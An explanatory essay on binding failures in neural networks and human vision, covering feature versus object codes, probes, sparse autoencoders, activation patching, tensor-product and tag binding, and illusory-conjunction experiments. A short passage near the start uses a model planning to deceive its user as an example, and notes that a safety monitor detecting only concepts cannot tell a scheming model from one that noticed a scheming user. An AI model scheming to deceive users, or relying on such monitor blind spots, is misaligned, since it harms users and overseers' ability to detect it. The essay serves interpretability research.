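# Binding failures in neural networks and what they mean for reading model beliefs

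## What binding is and how it fails

Binding is the representation of which properties belong to which entity. Any system that deals with several things at once needs it, because knowing that a scene contains something red and something square does not settle whether the square is red. Vision scientists have studied how people do this for more than thirty years. In *The Binding Problem 2.0*, Yu and Lau (2023) argue that the problem extends far beyond vision, to how people follow a conversation or attach an idea like "naughty" to one particular cat. It now also arises in artificial neural networks, both in vision-language models, which take in images and answer in text, and in language models that work with text alone.

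Take two scenes. One holds a red square and a blue circle, the other a blue square and a red circle. A list of the features present is the same for both: red, blue, square, circle. Only the pairing differs. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, have a compact notation for this. Their feature code has one entry per feature, 1 if the feature is anywhere in the scene and 0 if not. Their object code has one entry per possible object. Two colours and two shapes allow four objects, which gives:

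| Scene | Feature code (red, blue, square, circle) | Object code (red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle) |
|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Blue square, red circle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

You can work out the feature code from the object code, but not the reverse. A network that only adds up one vector per feature has just the feature code, so it can't tell these two scenes apart.

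The same problem arises in text. "The square is red. The circle is blue." becomes a different description if the colour words trade places. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters for safety by comparing "the model plans to deceive the user" with its reverse, in which the user plans to deceive the model. Both contain the concepts model, user, plan and deceive, but they differ in who is the deceiver and who is the target. This assignment is called role-filler binding. A safety monitor that detected only the four concepts would respond the same way to a scheming model and to a model that had noticed a scheming user. Word order isn't a reliable guide to the roles either, since "It is the user that the model plans to deceive" puts the user first even though the user is still the target. Dawlah and colleagues therefore varied role and word order independently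 in their test sentences.

"Entity" means a particular thing, not a kind of thing. Yu and Lau point out that some theories treat "the cat chased the mouse" as tying the role of chaser to the concept CAT, even though the sentence is about one cat on one occasion. In a story with two cats, a link from "chaser" to CAT doesn't specify which cat did the chasing.

### Four kinds of wrong answer

Misbinding means assigning a property to the wrong entity when both are present. Here is a scene, a question about it, and four ways to answer it incorrectly.

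*Scene: a red square on the left, a blue circle on the right. Question: what colour is the square?*

| Answer | Error | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Blue." | Misbinding | Blue is in the scene but belongs to the circle |
| "Green.", on every repeat | Invention | Nothing in the scene is green |
| "I see a blue circle and nothing red." | Miss | Red is in the scene and the answer leaves it out |
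| "Yellow.", then "blue.", then "purple." | Guess | The answers scatter, with no connection to the square |

Ordinary accuracy scores treat all four alike. Hallucination tests, which check whether the things a model mentions are in the image, catch "green" but can accept "blue", because there is blue in the image. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) makes the same distinction. A binding failure may explain a mistake about an object's colour or its role in a relation, but isn't needed to explain a mistake about whether an object exists. The study's multiple-choice questions therefore have graded wrong options. A colour question, for example, offers the colour of another object in the image and an unrelated colour, so the wrong option a model chooses is a clue to the kind of mistake it made. Over 200 images, accuracy on the compositional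 questions had almost no correlation (about −0.05) with errors about which objects were there, though the measure is noisy because there were only a few questions per image.

A model can miss an object in its description for several reasons, and *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) describes a way to tell them apart. When a model omitted an object, the researchers asked whether it could see anything near a given landmark, and then asked it to name what was there. Models fail to detect some objects, detect but misname others, and recognise still others but leave them out of the description.

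Guesses are the hardest to tell from misbindings, because a guess will sometimes match the other object's colour by chance. The usual remedy is to count answers over many trials. Suppose a model can choose from eight colours when asked the colour of a red square shown beside a blue circle. Over 100 trials, it answers red 70 times, blue 18 times, and each of the other six colours twice. If guesses are spread evenly over all eight colours, about 2 of the 18 blue answers are also guesses, and the other 16 are misbindings.

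Researchers on human memory do a more careful version of this calculation. Tabi, Husain and Manohar (2026), in *Evidence from multifeature whole-report in visual short-term memory*, describe the standard approach, which attributes each response to the object the question was about, another object, or a guess drawn uniformly from the possible answers. The assumption of uniform guessing is the weak point, because someone who has forgotten the square's colour but remembers seeing blue may sensibly say "blue". Counting colours cannot distinguish this informed guess from a misbinding. A system that had the feature list but no pairings would also be expected to guess this way. *There Is no Theory-Free Measure of "Swaps" in Visual Working Memory Experiments* warns that estimates of how often people misbind can shift a great deal with the assumptions of the model that produces them.

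Tabi and colleagues distinguish two errors that can be told apart only by asking about every object. If a person sees a red square and a blue circle, they might call the square blue. This is a full swap if they also call the circle red, and a one-way misattribution if they correctly call the circle blue.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) make the most direct use of this classification for vision-language models in *InstaBind-Lite*. They collected photographs of three to six objects of one kind, such as a row of cars, recorded the colour and position of each, and counted a wrong answer as misbinding only if it matched another object in the row. Six of the seven models misbound more often than they gave an answer that matched nothing in the row. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, misbound on 34% of all questions and gave an answer from outside the row on 8%.

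These errors could be misbindings or informed guesses. Xu and colleagues note that around 81% of the borrowed answers came from an object right next to the correct one, and take this as evidence of competition between neighbours. But about three quarters of their groups have only three members, and most pairs of objects in a row of three are adjacent. Given their group sizes, a model that picked one of the other objects at random would pick a neighbour about 60% of the time, if the questions covered every object equally. The model therefore picks neighbours more often than random choice would predict, but a fair share of its borrowed answers could still be informed guesses.

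A correct answer doesn't show that a model bound what it saw if the model could have answered from general knowledge. One of Chodavarapu's question types asks whether the man is wearing the pants or the pants are wearing the man. Six models scored between 66% and 95% on 500 such questions with a blank gray image in place of the photograph, using general knowledge to fill in the roles.

### Looking inside a model

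When a model gives a wrong answer, it may have lost the pairing, or it may have kept the pairing and still answered incorrectly. To find out which, researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes between input and answer.

Almost all current language models are transformers, a network design that splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each place in the sequence is a token position, and the model keeps a separate vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. For images, the positions are small square patches of the picture, and many vision models add a summary token meant to represent the whole. A mechanism called attention moves information between positions. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains that in language models this information moves only forwards. In "The square is red", the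 position of "square" therefore cannot hold the square's colour, because "red" comes later. Any record binding the colour to the square has to be at "red" or a later position.

A transformer is a stack of layers that update a vector, the residual stream, at each token position. Each layer reads these vectors and adds the result of its computation to them. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models Dawlah and colleagues studied, has 64 layers, and each vector contains 5,120 numbers. Anything the model has computed about the square by layer 40 must be somewhere in the vectors at layer 40.

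A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on those vectors. They run the model on many inputs whose answers they know, save the vector at some position and layer, and fit the classifier to predict the answer from the vector alone. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results. If the probe does well on inputs it never trained on, the information is decodable. However, a probe can learn something that merely correlates with the label. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes for true and false statements whose accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the test set included sentences with "not". A probe also shows what an outsider can recover from a vector, which may be more than the model uses.

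A feature dictionary needs no labels. Researchers train a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each vector *h* as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large fixed set:

*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ, with nearly all the *a*'s equal to zero.

Each direction *d* is a feature, and a feature is active when its *a* is above zero. People look at the inputs that activate a feature and give it a name, such as "red". The name usually describes a property but not the object that has it.

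Activation patching tests whether a model uses a piece of information. Researchers give the model the text "The square is red. The circle is blue." and ask for the colour of the square. They run it again with the colours swapped and save the activations. Then they repeat the original run, but replace the vector at one position and layer with the one saved from the swapped run. If the answer changes from "red" to "blue", that vector carried something the answer depended on. Replacing the vector at the word "red" before the first layer is equivalent to changing the word in the text, so the result is uninformative. A patch at a later position or layer can show where the model stores which colour goes with which shape.

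### What counts as a belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) sets out the standard philosophical sense of believing something, which is taking it to be the case. A person believes a whole proposition. In the entry's example, Kai believes that garden snails are hermaphrodites. Nobody can believe just "hermaphrodite" or just "red".

For a model, a belief is an internal state that represents something as true of an entity and guides what the model does. The second condition comes from the representational view of belief, which requires a representation to be available for reasoning and action. Herrmann and Levinstein call this requirement "use", and it is one of four they set for a belief-like representation in a language model. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that imagining is also a representation but does not aim at truth. A model writing fiction,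 for example, may represent a square as red without believing that it is.

On a rival view, a system's internal states hardly matter to what it believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) treats a system as having a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by supposing that it does. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) also judges beliefs by how well they predict behaviour, and leaves open whether they require any particular internal state. This may be the better account of belief, but it is of little help in interpreting activations, because anyone who infers a belief from an activation vector is already making a claim about an internal state.

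### From "red is active" to "the square is red"

Suppose a researcher finds that a feature named "red" is active while a model processes a red square and a blue circle. The feature will also be active for a blue square and a red circle. Its activity is equally consistent with "the square is red" and "the circle is red", so the researcher cannot infer either belief from it.

If we credit a property to whatever the model is processing where the feature is active, we can pick the wrong entity. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B, an open language model, descriptions of eight characters in a row, each with a trait such as bravery or patience that the text implied without naming. A probe recovered each character's trait almost perfectly from the vectors at the ends of that character's own sentences, but it also did well at recovering the previous character's trait from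 the same vectors. So a sign of bravery in the middle of Mark's description may be about George, the character described before him.

In this case, the model represented "the current character is brave" and "the previous character is brave" in nearly unrelated directions. A probe that learned both directions could still identify which character was brave, but a detector that responded to bravery in either form could not. When Bogdan and Lindsey asked the model which character had a given trait, it relied on the vectors at that character's own description and not on the copy stored with the next character, even though the copy was decodable.

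"The model takes the square to be red" is a much stronger claim than "red is active". It requires a state that concerns the square and differs between the two scenes. Changing that state must also change what the model does about the square, ideally without changing its answers about the circle. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) try to decode which property belongs to which entity. From "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." they try to decode WorksAs(Greg, nurse), whereas an ordinary probe or feature might give only "nurse". The counterpart for the deception sentences would be something like PlansToDeceive(model, user), with the two names in that order.

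## Theory: how a network can store features and lose their pairings

If a network produces the same vector whether the square in a scene is red or blue, no one can decode "the square is red" from that vector. Whether this happens depends on how the network combines the scene's features.

### Adding features

The feature code is what a network gets if it has one vector per feature, such as (1,0,0,0) for red and (0,0,1,0) for square, and adds up the features of each object and then the objects:

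Red square and blue circle: (1,0,1,0) + (0,1,0,1) = (1,1,1,1)

Blue square and red circle: (0,1,1,0) + (1,0,0,1) = (1,1,1,1)

An additive code represents a scene as the sum of its feature vectors, so a red square and a blue circle produce the same total as a blue square and a red circle. A decoder that receives only this total must give the same answer for both scenes, no matter how many layers it has or how much data it trains on. Longer or more elaborate feature vectors wouldn't help, because the sum would still be the same however the features are paired.

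Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, call this the superposition catastrophe, a name they take from the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg. The idea goes back at least to 1961, when Frank Rosenblatt described a simple case that Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2015) retell in *Binding via Reconstruction Clustering*. A system has one unit each for "square", "triangle", "top" and "bottom". A single object activates two units unambiguously. But a square above a triangle and a triangle above a square both activate all four, so the system can't tell them apart. Many popular image datasets around 2015 showed only one object per picture, so a network could do well on them without binding features together.

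### Multiplying features

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) proposed multiplying an object's features together before adding up the objects. Let red be (1,0) and blue (0,1), and let square be (1,0) and circle (0,1). Binding red to square means multiplying every number in the colour vector by every number in the shape vector. The result is a tensor product, in this case a matrix with a row for each colour and a column for each shape. In the table, scene A is the red square and blue circle, and scene B is the blue square and red circle.

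| | A: square | A: circle | B: square | B: circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two matrices differ, so they preserve the pairing. We can look up the square's colour by multiplying each row by the square's vector and adding up the results. For scene A, this gives 1 for red and 0 for blue.

Each cell stands for one combination of colour and shape, which makes this a conjunctive code. The disadvantage of such a code is that it needs many units. The test images of Huang and colleagues used eight colours and eight shapes, which need 16 units in an additive code but 64 in a conjunctive one. A third property with eight values would raise the totals to 24 and 512, and ten such properties would need 80 and more than a billion.

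A network that learned a separate unit for every combination would also have to learn each one from scratch, so training on green squares wouldn't help it with green triangles. Tensor products avoid this problem because the network computes each cell from the colour and shape vectors it already has, but the cells still take up the space.

Binding by multiplication doesn't always preserve the pairing. Suppose the model deceives the user while an auditor deceives a developer. If a network binds each party to a role, it stores "model" and "auditor" as deceivers, and "user" and "developer" as targets. It would store the same thing if the model deceived the developer and the auditor deceived the user. Smolensky gives an example with strings of letters, where a network that binds letters to first and second place can't distinguish "ab" and "cd" from "ad" and "cb". More specific roles solve this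 problem, such as "comes just before b" or, in the deception example, "deceives the user".

### Why similar things are easier to confuse

In the matrices above, the vectors for square and circle have a dot product, a measure of similarity, of 0. If square is (1,0) and circle is (0.6,0.8), both vectors still have length 1, but their dot product is 0.6. For the red square and blue circle, the network then stores a red row of (1,0) and a blue row of (0.6,0.8), so looking up the square's colour gives 1 for red and 0.6 for blue.

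Smolensky proved the general rule that, for shape vectors of equal length, the amount of the wrong colour a lookup returns is proportional to the cosine of the angle between them. If the vectors for square and circle had a dot product of 0.1, the lookup would return only 0.1 times the blue vector.

Red still has the highest score here. But if we add a blue triangle whose vector also has a dot product of 0.6 with the square's, the lookup returns 1 for red and 1.2 for blue. The network would then answer "blue", which is a misbinding.

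The network still stores the pairing, though. In the scene with two objects, looking up the colour with (1, −0.75) instead of the square's own vector gives exactly 1 for red and 0 for blue. Smolensky showed that an exact lookup like this always exists if none of the shape vectors is a weighted sum of the others. But the lookup vector depends on every other shape in the scene, and it amplifies noise, by a factor of 1.25 when the dot product is 0.6 and about 3.2 when it is 0.95. A probe could learn the exact lookup while the model itself used the square's own vector, and then the probe would be right about the square's colour when the model was wrong.

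### Slots, synchrony, tags and attention

Instead of using multiplication, a network can preserve pairings by giving each object its own slot, a separate set of numbers. This is similar to the "object file" that psychologists describe for each thing a person is keeping track of. The red square is (1,0,1,0) in one slot and the blue circle is (0,1,0,1) in another, and the network never adds them together.

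The difficulty is assigning objects to slots, and Greff and colleagues compare several designs for doing this. If the slots are interchangeable, the network needs some way to keep two of them from representing the same object. One slot per location makes this easier, but an object that moves may change slots, so the network has to recognize it as the same object. With one slot per category, the network has no slot for a second square.

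Von der Malsburg proposed that the brain pairs features by timing. Neurons for "red" and "square" would fire together, and neurons for "blue" and "circle" would fire together at a different moment. This is harder when a scene has two red objects, because the "red" neurons then have to fire in time with both. Evidence from brains also counts against the proposal. Scholte and de Haan (2025), in *Beyond binding*, report that synchrony at the proposed frequencies is too weak to bind neurons more than a few millimetres apart, and that neurons in the cortex respond just as well to inputs spread over as much as a tenth of a second. Standard transformers have no firing times, so they can't pair features this way.

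A network can also attach a tag to each object. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2020), in *Variable Binding for Sparse Distributed Representations*, describe a scheme in which each tag is a random list of +1s and −1s:

scene = *t*₁ ⊙ (red + square) + *t*₂ ⊙ (blue + circle)

Here *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the tags and ⊙ means multiplying two vectors number by number. If the network multiplies the whole scene by *t*₁ again, the first tag cancels out, because both +1 and −1 square to 1. This leaves red + square, plus noise from the other object. The noise matters less in longer vectors. Two random tags with 5,120 numbers each, the size of the vectors in Qwen3.6-27B, typically have a cosine of about ±0.014.

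These tags carry no information about the object, so two similar objects can have unrelated tags. Similarity still matters when the network looks for the square's tag, because the circle's tag will partly match too. But if the network picks the better match, it reads the square's colour with hardly any blue mixed in. Language models seem to use tags with a similar function, called binding IDs.

Finally, a network can process one object at a time. The red square alone gives (1,0,1,0), which is unambiguous even in an additive code. In feature integration theory, an influential account of human vision, attention selects objects one at a time in this way. Processing objects in sequence takes longer, and the network must store the result for the first object while it processes the second.

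### Generalisation and capacity

Conjunctive codes prevent confusion, but Frankland, Webb and Cohen argue in *No Coincidence, George* that a system needs other codes to cope with novelty. People constantly meet combinations they have never seen, and nobody could learn a code for each one in advance. A person with separate codes for colours and locations can represent a yellow square in the upper left the first time they see one.

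But the same codes then have to represent every object in view. Only temporary links, such as yellow with upper left and red with lower left, distinguish one object from another. These links interfere more as the number of objects grows, so a system that generalises well can handle only a few new things at once. Frankland and colleagues call this the curse of compositionality.

They modeled it with a Hopfield network, a type of memory that stores a pattern by strengthening the connections between units that are active together. Given part of a pattern, such as "green square", the network fills in the rest, such as its location. Hopfield networks work well up to a critical load, beyond which they often settle on a blend of several memories. The model reproduced several limits on human performance, including how many items people can hold in short-term memory and how many they can count at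 a glance (about three).

In a later draft, Frankland and colleagues discuss how a person can, with practice, build conjunctive codes for combinations that come up often. The limit therefore applies mainly to new combinations.

The trade-off is more convincing than any particular number. Researchers have designed versions of the Hopfield network that store far more, so a limit of three or four items depends on the kind of memory a system has. There is also independent support for the idea that the number of things present is what costs the most. Frady and colleagues use a result from compressed sensing, the study of how to pack mostly empty lists into shorter ones. If a list has *M* entries and only *K* of them are non-zero, a vector of length *N* can store it when

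*N* ≥ *C* · *K* · log(*M*/*K*)

where *C* is a constant. Let the list be every possible object, with five of them present. Going from 64 possible objects to a billion makes the required vector only about 7.5 times longer. Going from five objects present to ten, with a billion possible, nearly doubles it. A network can therefore pack a conjunctive code into far fewer than one unit per combination, as long as few objects are present at once. Recovering the objects from the packed vector takes a more elaborate calculation than a simple lookup, however, and a model might not perform it.

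### Does a vector for every token solve the problem?

The discussion so far concerns a single vector, but a transformer has one for each token position and so may avoid the problem. If the red square fills one patch of an image and the blue circle another, the model has (1,0,1,0) at one position and (0,1,0,1) at another. Greff and colleagues count both the vectors in self-attention models and the positions in an image network as kinds of slot.

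This is a good argument as long as the vectors stay separate. Huang and colleagues used the patch vectors of one vision model to recover about 92% of the information about which objects were present, compared with 48.5% when they used its summary token.

The model loses this protection if it averages the patches into one vector. The average of (1,0,1,0) and (0,1,0,1) is (0.5,0.5,0.5,0.5), and the other scene gives the same result. A pairing can survive averaging only if earlier layers have encoded it, for instance as a conjunctive feature at each patch. A "red and square" feature active at one patch is still nonzero in the average.

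Text creates a similar problem, because one position may have to carry facts about several entities. After "The square is red. The circle is blue. Both of them", a model that gathers information about both shapes at "them" needs some way to represent which colour belongs to which shape in a single vector. The model that Bogdan and Lindsey studied did this by using separate directions for the current and previous characters' traits. In Smolensky's terms, "current character" and "previous character" acted as roles.

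The model also has to combine separate vectors to answer a question. Attention scores each earlier position by how well it matches a query, uses softmax, the standard conversion, to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted sum. Suppose the query is for the square, whose position scores 5 while the circle's scores 3, the same ratio of 1 to 0.6. Softmax gives the square a weight of 0.88 and the circle 0.12, so the model retrieves mostly red with a little blue. With eight blue circles in the scene, their combined weight rises to 0.52 and blue overtakes red. If the scores were 10 and 6, the eight circles would have a combined weight of only 0.13. Separate positions therefore don't remove interference, though sharper attention can keep it low.

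*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of interference in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model that has separate vectors for different parts of an image. When asked to look for a target, such as a green T, among other coloured shapes, the model attended mainly to shapes that shared the target's colour or form, and less to shapes that shared neither.

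A single entity can span many token positions. A large object covers many patches, and a character in a story may come up in dozens of sentences. Even if the vector at each mention is unambiguous, the model still has to link the mentions to the same person. Keeping facts at separate positions solves the binding problem only when each fact is stored with its own entity and the model can find the right position when the fact is needed.

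### The view that there is no binding problem

Some vision scientists reject the binding problem itself. Vincent Di Lollo argued in 2012 that it is ill-posed, and Wolfe replied the same year in *The binding problem lives on*. Scholte and de Haan, drawing on newer evidence, argue that the problem arises only if the brain first splits a scene into colour, shape and motion, and that it doesn't. Neurons in the visual cortex tend to respond to several features at once. In a study of more than 300 stroke patients, Scholte, de Haan and their colleagues found no consistent link between damage to a particular region and trouble with a particular feature, such as colour. Features also go together in predictable ways in nature, as colour and texture do in fruit. People make binding errors mainly in experiments that briefly show arbitrary combinations of features, which Scholte and de Haan take as a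 sign that the task is artificial.

They also cite deep neural networks as systems that see well without a binding problem, because the networks never separate the features. Arnold (2026), in *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence*, objects that their account leaves important evidence about human vision unexplained, and that artificial networks don't face the same constraints as brains.

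The claim about networks is too strong, whatever the truth about brains. Any system that uses an additive code loses pairings, so the important question is how far a given network reuses its features, which researchers can measure. Haputhanthri and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B images of a single coloured shape and compared its vectors for different objects. If the model had a completely separate code for each combination, a red square would be no more similar to a red circle than to a blue circle. Instead, objects with one feature in common were moderately similar. The model's similarities had a correlation of 0.93 with the pattern expected from reused features and 0.63 with the pattern expected from separate codes. The 0.63 could arise without any separate codes, because the two expected patterns themselves have a correlation of about 0.63, given four colours, four shapes and half similarity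 for objects that share one feature.

A model that reuses features may still keep their pairings by other means. Scholte and de Haan's alternative is to rely on which features usually go together. That may be enough to connect yellow with a banana, but it can't help with arbitrary facts. When a model reads that Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, no regularity in the world determines which of them is the nurse, so the model has to keep track of the pairing itself.

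## Human experiments on illusory conjunctions

People make binding errors too. After a glimpse of a red O and a blue X, someone may report a red X, an error psychologists call an illusory conjunction. These errors are rare in everyday life, so experimenters usually show several coloured shapes for a fraction of a second while people attend to something else. Anne Treisman proposed a theory that predicted these errors, and researchers have argued ever since about whether it explains them.

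### Feature integration theory

According to feature integration theory, the visual system first analyses a scene into separate features, and attention then selects objects one at a time. Treisman's *Visual Coding of Features and Objects* describes a set of maps, each for a feature such as red or horizontal. Activity in the map for red indicates that something is red, but not which thing. All the maps connect to a master map of locations. When a person attends to one place, the visual system retrieves the features at that place from every map and joins them into an object. A person who spreads attention over the whole scene can know which features are present but not how they are combined.

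Search times gave the theory early support. People find a green item among items of other colours equally fast, however many items there are. They take about 60 milliseconds longer for each extra item when looking for a green T among green Hs and brown Ts, as if checking the letters one by one. But Treisman also found that people detect some combinations, such as a particular colour and size, very quickly, so binding doesn't always make search slow.

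In another experiment, people had to say which of two targets, an orange letter or an H, appeared among red Os and blue Xs. When they misjudged the target's location by more than one square, they still identified it correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Treisman concluded that people can know what is present without knowing where it is. If so, features should sometimes recombine wrongly when people can't attend to each object in turn.

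### Treisman and Schmidt's experiments

Treisman and Schmidt (1982), in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*, tested this prediction. In one experiment they showed a row of coloured letters with a black digit at each end, for about 200 milliseconds by Treisman's later account. Participants had to report both digits first, which forced them to spread their attention. They then reported any letters they had seen, with their colours. They reported illusory conjunctions on about a third of trials, nearly as often as correct pairings.

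A second experiment compared two kinds of mistake. Prinzmetal (1981), in *Principles of feature integration in visual perception*, describes how participants reported the digits and then said whether the display had contained a particular coloured letter. For a red N, the displays might be:

| Display | Example | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Target present | Red N, green X, blue S | 68% |
| Both features present, in different letters | Green N, red X, blue S | 35% |
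| Only one feature present | Green N, brown X, blue S | 22% |

In the last row, people could say "yes" only by misperceiving a feature or guessing. In the row above, they could also do so by giving the N the X's colour. Treisman and Schmidt attributed the difference of 13 percentage points between the rows to such misbindings.

However, someone who remembered red and an N separately might say "yes" without having seen a red N. Treisman and Schmidt addressed this objection with a third task, in which people judged whether any two of five coloured letters were identical. The displays varied in how many ways their features could be recombined to create a false match. This number predicted people's errors, even after allowing for how many features the letters shared.

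Two further experiments tested the role of attention directly. The displays had four coloured shapes between two digits, and the shapes varied in size and were either filled or hollow. After the display disappeared, a marker showed which shape to describe. People reported features of the other shapes more often than features that weren't in the display. When Treisman and Schmidt removed the digits and marked the shape's location in advance, this difference disappeared. They took this as evidence that focused attention prevents misbinding.

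### Separating misbindings from guesses

The excess matters because some guesses match another item by luck, as in the earlier example of a model choosing from eight colours. If people guess evenly among four wrong colours, one of which is in the display, a quarter of their wrong guesses will match it, so only matches above that quarter count as misbindings.

Henderson and McClelland (2020), in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, used four colours, two of which were absent from each display. They therefore estimated misbindings as

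conjunction errors − ½ × colour errors

where a conjunction error gives the target letter the other letter's colour, and a colour error gives it an absent one. In their first experiment, people made conjunction errors on 7.9% of trials and colour errors on 5.9%, counting only trials on which they got the digits right. Guessing would explain about 3 points of the 7.9, leaving about 5% as misbindings.

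This correction can subtract too much. The two letters in Henderson and McClelland's displays never had the same colour, so if the X was red and the O blue, someone who saw the O's colour could rule out blue for the X. They would then guess only red or an absent colour, which inflates the colour errors without adding any conjunction errors. Henderson and McClelland suggest this may be why the estimate in one of their experiments came out slightly below zero. *Effect of feature similarity on illusory conjunctions* (Ivry and Prinzmetal, 1991) avoided this problem by giving both letters the same colour on some trials, so that the colour of one revealed nothing about the other.

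The correction can also subtract too little, because it counts an informed guess as a misbinding if the person picks the other letter's colour.

### Similarity, distance and grouping

Ivry and Prinzmetal tested whether people misbind colours more often when the colours are similar. They showed people two coloured letters for about 90 milliseconds and asked for the colour of one. Red and orange counted as similar, as did green and blue. After correction for guessing, people misbound on 14.6% of trials with similar colours and 8.1% with dissimilar ones. When asked instead for the shape of the letter in a given colour, they misbound on 10.0% of trials with similar letters, such as W and M, and 3.9% with dissimilar ones.

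Part of the colour difference may come from the correction, which assumes that people are equally likely to choose any wrong colour. If someone mistakes a green letter for blue and the other letter is blue, the answer counts as a conjunction error. The colour errors on that trial would have to be red or orange, which people rarely confuse with green, so the correction is too small. Ivry and Prinzmetal recognised that the two kinds of error are hard to separate and ran another version with five letters and no digits. People then named an absent colour less than 1% of the time, but still made conjunction errors on 25.6% of trials with similar colours and 22.1% with dissimilar ones. The effect of colour similarity therefore seems real but modest. The effect for letters was larger in the corresponding experiment, at 18.8% against 8.3%.

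Informed guessing could produce the similarity effect, although Ivry and Prinzmetal argued that the effect shows illusory conjunctions are more than informed guesses. They reasoned that someone choosing between two colours they had seen would have no reason to be wrong more often when the colours were similar. But a person may have a vague impression that the X was a warm colour. That impression is enough to choose red if the display contained red and green, but if it contained red and orange, the person still has to guess and will be wrong more often.

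These experiments also don't test Smolensky's result about similar vectors, which concerns the property used to look something up. Ivry and Prinzmetal varied the similarity of the possible answers, such as the colours when people had to report a colour. Treisman and Schmidt had varied other properties, and found that people were as likely to give a large triangle the colour of a small outlined circle as the colour of another large triangle. But a marker told people which shape to describe, so they looked it up by location.

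Distance also matters, but its effect depends on attention. Cohen and Ivry (1989), in *Illusory Conjunctions Inside and Outside the Focus of Attention*, presented two coloured letters inside or outside the area people were attending to. People misbound letters outside this area only when they were less than 1° apart, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length, but could misbind letters inside it at any distance tested. Cohen and Ivry concluded that attention works like a spotlight that can expand or shrink, and that it joins whatever features fall inside it.

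Prinzmetal held distance constant and varied how the display was grouped. Participants looked for a plus sign among circles that formed two lines. Some displays had no plus but contained one horizontal and one vertical stroke in separate circles. When the two strokes were in the same line of circles, participants reported a plus on 22% of trials. When the strokes were equally far apart but in different lines, participants reported a plus on 15%. For displays with two strokes of the same orientation, the rates were 7% and 5%, respectively.

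Distance and grouping affect which features people combine, so features are not as free to recombine as Treisman first proposed. If the visual system recorded features without any location, neither should have an effect. A system that recorded rough locations could produce both effects. It could also explain why illusory conjunctions are rare outside the laboratory, where features that are close together or grouped usually belong to the same object.

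### Damage to the parietal cortex

Brain damage can produce illusory conjunctions even when displays are not brief and there is no second task. The clearest case is a patient, RM, who had damage to both parietal lobes, regions towards the top and back of the brain that help people locate things. RM had Balint's syndrome, which makes it hard to see more than one object at a time or to reach for objects accurately.

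Friedman-Hill, Robertson and Treisman first reported RM's severe binding problems in 1995. When they showed him two letters in different colours, he often combined the shape of one with the colour of the other. Robertson, Treisman and colleagues recount in *The Interaction of Spatial and Object Pathways* (1997) that he did this even when he was looking directly at one of the letters and had up to ten seconds to answer. He made similar errors with size. Bernstein and Robertson found in *Illusory Conjunctions of Color and Motion With Shape Following Bilateral Parietal Lesions* that he also often attributed one letter's motion to the other.

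*Attention and Feature Integration* (Cohen and Rafal, 1991) describes a patient with a parietal lesion that mainly affected one side of her vision, so each side could serve as a control for the other. When she had to identify digits in the middle of a display, she made far more illusory conjunctions on the side opposite her lesion than on the other side. Without the digit task, her errors on the affected side fell sharply. This suggests that the lesion and the demands on her attention combined to cause the errors.

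Both cases fit a theory in which attention to a location binds the features there, but they don't show that healthy people must attend to objects one at a time. Henderson and McClelland built a computer model of vision that processes a few objects at once. When they simulated damage to the model, it showed the difficulties with multiple objects seen in Balint's syndrome. The patients are therefore better evidence that binding depends on location than that binding must happen one object at a time.

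### Does divided attention cause the errors?

Navon and Ehrlich (1995), in *Illusory conjunctions*, pointed out that Treisman and Schmidt's experiments with and without digits differed in three ways besides attention. Without the digits, people knew in advance where the target would be, saw the display for a different length of time, and could answer at once instead of holding the shape in memory while they reported the digits. Any of these differences could have affected the errors.

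Navon and Ehrlich asked people whether a given item had appeared among three others, with or without a second task of matching two digits. They varied how long the display lasted and how soon each question followed it. Conjunction errors outnumbered feature errors with or without the second task. Navon and Ehrlich argued that this excess follows simply from how the two errors are defined. If someone is asked about a "red N" after seeing a green N and a red X, both parts are familiar, and a false "yes" is a conjunction error. After a green N and a brown X, only the N is familiar, and a false "yes" is a feature error. The extra familiar part makes conjunction errors more likely, even if attention plays no part in binding.

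Their experiment weakens the claim that the excess appears only when attention is divided, but it doesn't explain all the evidence for misbinding. In Prinzmetal's displays, the horizontal and vertical strokes were present whether or not they were in the same group, so familiarity with the parts can't explain why grouping changed the number of illusory pluses.

After several of their experiments failed to produce any illusory conjunctions, Henderson and McClelland returned to Cohen and Ivry's method. They showed people two digits and two coloured letters in a row. One letter was the target, and the other was always an O, which people ignored. The researchers varied the digit task and the order of the answers.

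| Experiment | Participants | Task | Estimated misbindings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | Report the digits, then the letter | 5.1% |
| 2 | 17 | Ignore the digits | −0.9% |
| 3 | 18 | Report the letter, then the digits | 1.4%, not reliably above zero |
| 4 | 17 | As in experiment 1, with more trials and more possible letters | 5.2% |
| 5, digits first | 20 | Learn the order only after the display | 8.6% |
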